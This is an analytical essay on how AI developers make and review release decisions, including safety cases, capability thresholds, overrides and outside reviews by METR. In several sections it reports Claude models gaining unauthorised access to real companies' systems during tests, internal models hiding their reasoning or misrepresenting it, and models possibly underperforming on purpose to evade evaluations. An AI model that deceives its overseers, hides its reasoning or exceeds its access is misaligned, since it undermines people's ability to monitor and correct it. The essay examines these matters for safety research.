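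Safety engineers doubt that arguments about AI yet qualify as safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare research on AI safety cases with the engineering practice it borrowed from. Engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. Much of the AI research instead starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests for bird strikes are only one step in that process.

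Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in how AI researchers identify hazards. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who would decide. Another proposal cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. AI developers also lack established standards like those railway suppliers use to derive detailed safety requirements. This last gap matters most for overrides, because without an agreed standard for accepting a case, nobody can tell whether an assessor has departed from it.

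Feakins and colleagues accept that some older methods, such as mathematical proofs about software, will not transfer to a technology as new as AI. Such proofs already struggle with simpler programs. They think other methods will transfer, including hazard logs and a named owner for each residual risk. They illustrate their approach with an argument that developers have controlled two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, by measures taken during development, at release and afterwards, but they did not try it on a real release decision. Their criticism also fits the research papers better than it fits Anthropic's latest reports, which cover some models that only the company's own staff use.

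Many release decisions depend on a capability threshold, which is simpler than a safety case. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, then decides whether a new model has reached it. This takes little judgment when test results are clear, but when they aren't, someone still has to decide. That person may be filling a gap in the argument rather than overriding it.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them?

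Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

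The board and the Trust usually receive the report after the two executives have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The executives don't have to explain in writing why they rejected a colleague's criticism. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. But an employee has no breach to report if they think the chief executive misjudged the risk while following the policy. NASA's Formal Dissent, which management has to answer, covers that situation.

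Anthropic must publish its reasons, including why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It may remove sensitive material but must disclose each removal, and at least 200 employees see the complete report. Anthropic schedules these reports separately from model releases, so a new model can come out between two reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis.

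OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, separates advice from decisions more clearly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation that leadership can accept or reject. The board can reverse leadership's decision. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, is the closest of the three to engineering practice. When a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, the company prepares a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release. Neither framework commits its company to publishing the full documents behind a decision.

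Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. When a company has written only that it may consider a step, a reader can't tell whether it has overridden its own rule. The scoring relied partly on judgment, and it measured what companies had promised on paper in 2025, which may be better or worse than what they do.

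### Caution without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These included tighter protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which was significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make such weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. In one trial in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

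Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

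Both judgments were cautious, but Anthropic's was not an override. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of the kind in force at the time, let the company proceed if it either showed that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or applied the stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't show that its model was far enough away, so it applied the safeguards, as the policy required, without anyone having to prove that the danger was real. OpenAI's decision is closer to an override because the company went beyond what its evidence had established.

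These decisions were also less disruptive than a refusal would have been. Both AI systems went on sale, whereas the assessor of the level crossing has to keep the road closed while investigating. The safeguards mainly burden people with legitimate questions. In its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. When caution does so little harm, a fairly small chance of real danger is enough to justify it. The two decisions are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if caution meant keeping a product off the market.

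Anthropic has since made a more expensive choice. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The company's policy expressly allows it to pause in circumstances that its written commitments do not cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fairly describes an override to stop when he argues that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

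Readers of the 2025 announcements could check the reported test scores and the descriptions of the safeguards, but it is much harder to check from outside whether the safeguards are running. For example, outsiders learned from Anthropic's August Risk Report that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

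### A survey of sixteen employees

By early 2026, some of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher there. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so a high score no longer showed whether the model was close to the threshold or past it.

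Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. It also asked how much the model increased their productivity, and the answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Five of the 16 at first left the possibility of such a replacement open or called it likely. Anthropic contacted those five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, and reported that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed after this follow-up that the model could become such a replacement.

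Asking people what they meant is reasonable, because survey respondents often misunderstand questions. But Anthropic described no similar check on the other 11, some of whom may have imagined too high a threshold or become less sceptical on reflection. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can correct false alarms, but it can't show whether the other answers missed a real problem. Sending the same clarification to all 16 and publishing both sets of answers would have provided stronger evidence with almost no extra work.

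The staff were well placed to answer part of the question, because they used Claude for research every day and got the quick feedback on its mistakes that good intuition requires. They had much less experience predicting how much three months of new tools would help a model that had only just appeared. They also worked for the company that wanted to release it. The system card gave the totals and Anthropic's account of the follow-up, but not the conversations that changed the result.

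On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This judgment was permissive, because the policy had called for models to be well short of a threshold and Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because a danger was difficult to rule out, but it used staff opinion to rule the danger out for Opus 4.6.

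The practical difference was smaller than this suggests. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the announcement. Anthropic said it wrote these reports because it distrusted subjective assessments. Readers therefore got an argument they could examine, though Anthropic did not accept that its policy required one.

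### Which number would have been high enough?

Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. No company can test this directly, so experts have to infer the answer from safer exercises.

The judgment has been close for several models in a row. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

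The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence from the system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which people used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Some of the results look alarming and others reassuring:

| Finding | Direction |
|---|---|
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5 | Towards the threshold |
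| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | Towards the threshold |
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Away from it |
| The model often overestimated how new its ideas were | Away from it |

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict. A plan that experts consider unworkable is a poor substitute for a world-leading specialist, however much time it saves. But Mowshowitz objects to how the company reached the verdict, calling such threshold decisions "a function of vibes" and asking what result would have crossed the threshold. If saving 15 days of work isn't enough, a reader can't tell whether saving 30 would be, or whether a feasibility score of 5 would outweigh the errors of judgment.

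Without that information, the ruling can't be classified as an override, because the exercise produced no verdict to override. Readers can judge from the reported results whether Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but not whether it applied the same standard in November as in September. Repeated close calls make this more worrying. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, and reviewers mostly ask whether the latest increase was alarming, models may cross the threshold without any single increase being large enough to make reviewers stop. Mowshowitz thinks the latest increase probably did not cross the threshold, but doubts that this method would detect in advance the model that does.

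Anthropic has good reason to withhold some details, because a precise account of which plans failed, and why, could help somebody improve them. That reason applies much less to the standard. The company could publish the feasibility score that would change its decision without telling anyone how to achieve it.

### Two answers in two days

Anthropic has also had difficulty defining its threshold for automated AI research. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The second test requires twice the normal rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. For example, if a year's gains in computing power and efficiency would normally make models 9 times better, those gains would have to make them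 about 81 times better.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. The second statement is a cautious use of judgment, because Anthropic did not wait for a model that clearly qualified.

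Mowshowitz agrees with the company on biology but rejects its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. In a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

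Part of this dispute is over the baseline. A speed-up of 1.9 is measured against the same research done without AI, whereas Anthropic's policy compares the overall rate of progress with the rate in earlier years. If progress from other sources were declining, AI could almost double the pace of research while the overall rate stayed the same, and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this explicit only in July 2026, when it revised the definition and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasoning is defensible, since a steady overall trend is less alarming than an accelerating one. But Anthropic has to apply the threshold itself, and it rewrote the definition as its models were getting closer to meeting it, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the revision was a clarification or a convenient change.

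### Why developers prefer judgment to fixed rules

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was more rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In February 2026, it also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid.

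The experience with Opus 4.6 supports the argument about tests. A rule that tied the threshold to those automated tests would have treated the model as a replacement for a researcher, although by the final count nobody who used it thought it was one. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

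Anthropic also had a competitive reason for dropping the promise to pause. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That could be true, but the argument would apply even if every test gave a perfect answer. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their own risk against their competitors' could lower standards together.

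Critics also feel that the company changed the terms. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that, in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had presented it as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. Karnofsky can be right about what the policy allowed, and the commenter about what people understood. When a company can revise its own commitment, the commitment makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

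The most important change may be how the policy treats uncertainty. Under the policy that covered Opus 4, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the current policy, a model counts as meeting the threshold for automated research only if Anthropic determines that it does. That determination affects whether a heavily redacted Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer, so uncertainty can now lead to less scrutiny. Thiokol's managers shifted the burden of proof in a similar way the night before the Challenger launch.

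## What follows for AI safety cases if overrides cannot be audited?

Outside reviewers have examined some AI developers' safety arguments in detail. They found plenty to criticise in the reasoning, but found it much harder to tell whether that reasoning had persuaded the developers.

### Four person-months on one safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it. DeepMind concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

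*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, asking what the top claim covered, checking each step, weighing the evidence and building arguments against the conclusion. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the team worked from published documents.

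The most damaging defeater concerned DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but the loss from the CrowdStrike update is well above it, and one counterexample is enough to refute the premise. DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing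 AI models with employees.

Other defeaters concerned what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and its "internal deployment" could have meant use within one laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

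They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify using the system:

- The tests cannot establish that the abilities are absent. They are narrow, the model may have underperformed on purpose, and the system people use will have tools and memory that the tested one lacked.
- The case relies on human oversight without describing it. AI models can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check.
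- The case covers only the finished product. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence about how an organisation develops and runs a system.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a document that supports a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether it had supported one. The model's published documentation cited the case, while a later DeepMind framework described this part of the company's work as exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes the company might have had in mind, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

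### What the first reading caught

The team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the concerns later developed in the structured analysis. The reviewers could also tell then that the case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. If they had been working closely with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case almost immediately and asked for the missing information.

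The structured work turned the team's early doubts into objections that DeepMind could answer. Instead of just saying "I don't believe this premise", the team could give a counterexample and explain what the premise's cited sources did and did not support. The early doubts that the team had no time to develop were also good. For instance, a model may not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, and it may be able to scheme a little even if it can't do so reliably.

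This is encouraging for the uneasy assessor of the level crossing, because experienced readers' first impressions were often worth pursuing. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate intuition from method, because all six had studied the method the week before and already knew what to look for. It also covers early doubts that the team failed to follow up but leaves out those that turned out to be mistaken, so it gives no false alarm rate.

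### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has had much better access to Anthropic's arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a bad motive might be simple for the model, and that training could make the concealment a habit that never appeared in its written reasoning.

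METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. No reader could have discovered this by checking the logic of the first draft.

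METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and separates METR's opinion of each claim from its opinion of the reasoning behind it:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training is relatively unlikely to have produced dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The company's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
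| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's abilities make ambitious harmful action very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |
| Overall, the risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

The uncertain claim matters because a failure to find dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. Under Assurance 2.0, doubt about a claim the argument needs would leave the top claim unsupported until someone resolved the doubt. METR agreed with the top claim anyway, and said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

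This case has the same form as an override to proceed, because METR found the argument inadequate but accepted its conclusion partly for a reason outside the argument. It was not an actual override, since METR doesn't approve models. METR disclosed this reason, so readers can assess it. A few weeks without incident are some evidence against obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence that a model isn't hiding its goals.

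The absence of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed a set of records that the company noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in testing rather than in public use, so METR's statement in March was still true, but no one, including METR's reviewers, could have taken the incident into account. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

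By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The disagreement matters because, if today's models are safe due to their limited ability, each more capable model weakens the argument, whereas effective safeguards might have continued to work for longer.

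### Evidence that only the reviewer saw

The August report had a public version and a fuller internal one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read the public version as carefully would therefore have been more reassured than METR was, and could not have discovered the difference.

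Something similar happened with the pace of AI research. Anthropic's public report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was compatible with all of this but left out the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

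Withheld evidence seems to be getting more important. METR judged in March that the passages Anthropic had removed from the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, no redacted information was important to the conclusions beyond what METR noted. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because research methods are more commercially sensitive than most subjects and a reviewer who sees more has more to leave out. Readers of the October assessment still lack most of the strongest evidence for its conclusions.

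### Where do employees' doubts go?

The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety.

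OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Six days later, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. The employees' doubts may have contributed to that decision, or the executives may have reached it independently, and the company's public explanation is consistent with either.

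Anonymous sources are weak evidence of how common a view is, since a reporter hears mostly from people who want to talk. But some of the doubts were specific. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it. That is a defeater for any claim that people can detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. In a safety case, it would be attached to that claim and someone would have to answer it, but a reader of a news article can't tell which model or claim it concerns, or whether the company has already dealt with it.

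Researchers also express doubts publicly. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Such an estimate concerns the whole course of AI development, and someone can hold it while believing the current model is safe to release, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about a particular decision.

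Anthropic's staff can criticise a draft Risk Report, and the board receives their criticism. In 2025, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the pilot report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its policy related to sabotage risks. That answer is useful, but reports of noncompliance would not include a misjudgment that broke no rule.

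A staff survey records doubts more directly, as long as the answers aren't later changed under pressure. In its March review, METR thought Anthropic might have pressured the five employees who had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6 to change their minds when it followed up with them. METR was very uncertain how much pressure there was.

### Checking the document or checking the decision

An audit of a safety case tests whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. It tests the company's decision only if the company decided for those reasons. Suppose an executive approves a model because the last six releases went well, but the argument on file is about the model's limited abilities. Whether a reviewer finds that argument sound or seriously flawed, the review doesn't test the executive's real reason. DeepMind's reviewers may have been in this position, since they could not establish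 that anybody had relied on the case they spent three months examining.

The timing of METR's reviews raises the same difficulty. Opus 4 had been on sale for three months when METR began its official review of the pilot report, and Opus 4.6 was already public when METR reviewed the argument about its risks. The reviews improved the documents. Over successive drafts of the 2025 review, the significant issues METR raised fell from six to three, and the minor ones from 17 to nine. But these improvements could not have affected the decision to release the model. Repairing an argument after the decision makes it a better guide for next time but a less faithful record of what people knew and thought when they decided.

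The reviews are still useful. The correction about training pressure added to what is known about the model, regardless of why Anthropic's executives released it. A company can also withdraw or restrict a model after release if a reviewer finds a serious enough problem. But outsiders can't treat a review of the safety case as a review of the decision to release the model.

### Nobody learns whose doubts were sound

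Companies could learn from doubts they overrule, but only if they know who held them and when. Suppose a company assesses twenty models, and four later turn out to have a serious fault. One employee had doubted four models, including three of the faulty ones. A second had doubted four others, one of them faulty. The first employee's next doubt deserves much more attention than the second's. If the file records only that "some staff had concerns" about eight models, four of them faulty, both employees appear to be right half the time.

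Four doubts each are too few to rule out luck, but a company that kept no names or dates could not make the comparison at all. Memory is a poor substitute for those records. The January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 came to light in August. By then, anyone who had been uneasy about the model in January might have forgotten their unease or might remember it as stronger than it was.

The people who overrule doubts also need such a record. An executive who has dismissed ten warnings without a visible disaster may conclude that warnings are usually wrong, even though some of the dangers may not have come to light yet.

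### The pull towards release

A release brings in revenue quickly, while the harm from a hidden fault may come late, fall on other people or never happen. That gives even sincere executives a reason to decide close calls in favour of proceeding. The time a review takes adds to the pressure. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case needed three months for a single round, without a second in which DeepMind answered and the reviewers replied. A company in a hurry will be tempted to skip such a review.

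Dario Amodei disputes that commercial pressure decides what Anthropic does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to a critic, which lists steps that lost the company money or political goodwill, including strict biological safeguards and support for a state AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial but suspects that other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. The November pause also supports Amodei's view, and together these examples refute the idea that Anthropic always puts profit first.

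Publicly known overrides can't show how often caution prevails, because the two kinds of override are not equally visible. If a company holds back a model, customers notice the delay, and the company has good reason to explain that it was being careful. If it releases a model on weaker evidence than usual, outsiders see an ordinary release. A list of publicly known overrides will therefore consist mostly of cautious ones, even at a company that more often errs toward release. Accident reports have the opposite bias, since they contain a disproportionate number of warnings that proved justified.

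### A case that nobody understands

Language models can now draft a long safety case and rewrite any passage a reviewer dislikes. If they did this, the number of open objections would fall, as it did over the drafts of METR's 2025 review, but the fall would be weaker evidence that the objections had been resolved. One of METR's objections led somebody at Anthropic to find out what had happened in training. A model asked to deal with the same objection might write a paragraph that satisfied the reviewer without anyone finding this out.

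The team that reviewed DeepMind's case describes how this could happen gradually. People first give an AI system small tasks and check the results closely. As the results prove good, they hand over more and check less, until nobody understands the work well enough to notice when it goes wrong. This can happen even if the system has no hidden aims. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may well catch mistakes, but it can't replace the understanding of the executives who have to decide.

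If the person who signs a safety case can't follow it, something else must have persuaded them, perhaps trust in the team or a run of good releases. Their approval is then a holistic judgment, although the file records it as a decision based on an argument. The Personal Understanding Statement was a response to this worry. Without something like it, an override to proceed can go unnoticed even by the person who signs.

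### Secrecy, private records and honest judgment

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable in both its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, and thought that publishing the removed passages would have told the public little about the risk. Anthropic said the much larger redactions in METR's October assessment protected information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast also has a safety reason to support it. Both reasons apply mainly to research methods and results. A competitor would gain little from learning whether a decision followed the written argument or how many people disagreed with it, even if the chief executive had overruled three reviewers.

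Some of the missing records do exist. Anthropic published an internal review alongside its pilot report in 2025. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists further material the company shared privately, including an internal review of the February report and details of the follow-up to the staff survey. METR, an outside organization, can therefore examine some of Anthropic's judgments, on terms that Anthropic sets.

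Those terms have varied. Anthropic could veto the March review and the October misalignment review. It could also edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November publications, but METR could disclose that it had done so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has social ties to AI companies' employees, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

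That goes too far as a judgment of the reviews themselves. METR published severe criticism under a veto, and says it changed none of its conclusions in the October misalignment review during Anthropic's pre-publication checks. But in each of these reviews METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A veto matters most when the reviewer thinks a model is dangerous, and that case hasn't been tested. Throughout the Opus 4.6 review, METR was allowed to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared.

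The remaining reply is that demanding reasons may make the record worse. Someone who approves a model on experience and instinct, and must then fill in a box marked "grounds", will probably write a plausible reason. Later reviewers will test that reason, perhaps for months. They would be better off reading "I could not fault the objection, but I judged the model safe enough", because they would then know to check how good that person's past judgments were. METR did something close to this in its March review when it acknowledged that its confidence depended partly on a few uneventful weeks. An honest judgment without a reason is better than an invented reason, provided that someone records that it was a judgment and who made it.

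## How can an override be made disciplined and reviewable?

When a bank employee overrides a credit rating that a method produced, the bank must be able to find that override later and see how it turned out. Assessors of safety cases could borrow much of this practice, and they also have some of their own tools for recording and testing doubts.

### How banks treat overridden ratings

Under the *IRB approach* (internal ratings-based approach), banks that meet certain conditions may use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital to hold against losses. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, sets this international standard, and the current version took effect in January 2023. When experts assign the ratings, the bank must specify when its officers may depart from the result, which officers may do so, and how far. When a statistical model assigns them, the bank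 must name the people who approve overrides, and it must monitor cases where someone left out a variable or altered an input. The rule ends by requiring banks to "identify overrides and separately track their performance."

Someone who dislikes a model's answer can change its inputs, and the new answer will still look like the model's own. An assessor who calls thin test reports "sufficient" does much the same thing to a safety argument.

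Other rules make the override easier to judge. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, whoever completes or approves a rating must not stand to benefit directly from the loan. The bank must keep a record of each rating's date, the key data and the person or model responsible. It must refresh the rating at least once a year, and sooner if important news about the borrower emerges. People who combine a model's result with their own judgment need written guidance for doing so, and must consider relevant information that the model ignores.

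The Basel Committee's rule on overrides does not require a written reason for each one. It relies more on results, which works because a bank has many borrowers and soon learns which have stopped paying. A bank that gives a borrower a worse grade may still make the loan, and then it finds out whether the grade was right. An assessor who keeps a level crossing closed does not find out whether that decision was right. Even banks have difficulty checking ratings when very few borrowers default, and the Bank for International Settlements guidelines (BIS, 2026) deal with that case separately.

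### A form for doubts

Safety assessors can't count on results, so they need better records of their reasons. The most complete template so far is the Defeater Card, Gohar and colleagues' form for documenting defeaters. It has to meet 16 criteria drawn from their survey of 46 papers. Some concern where a doubt came from, such as the event that prompted it and the version of the system it applied to. Others concern how far a remedy works, what risk remains, and what should prompt another look at the doubt. The card also has room for rebuttals and for disagreements between reviewers. Gohar and colleagues want people to keep rejected arguments, because these can be as informative to an auditor as accepted ones.

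One of the two case studies concerns a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. According to the safety case, the drone reliably detects hazards in the air because it combines several kinds of sensor, and one can make up for another's faults. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce one another's errors, which happened in 15 of 100 test missions, and the remedy is not available on every aircraft.

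A completed card can still contain a weak answer. The drone card lists glare, radar clutter and partial cloud as causes, but its main remedy only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the card puts the problem and the remedy on one page, a reviewer can notice the mismatch.

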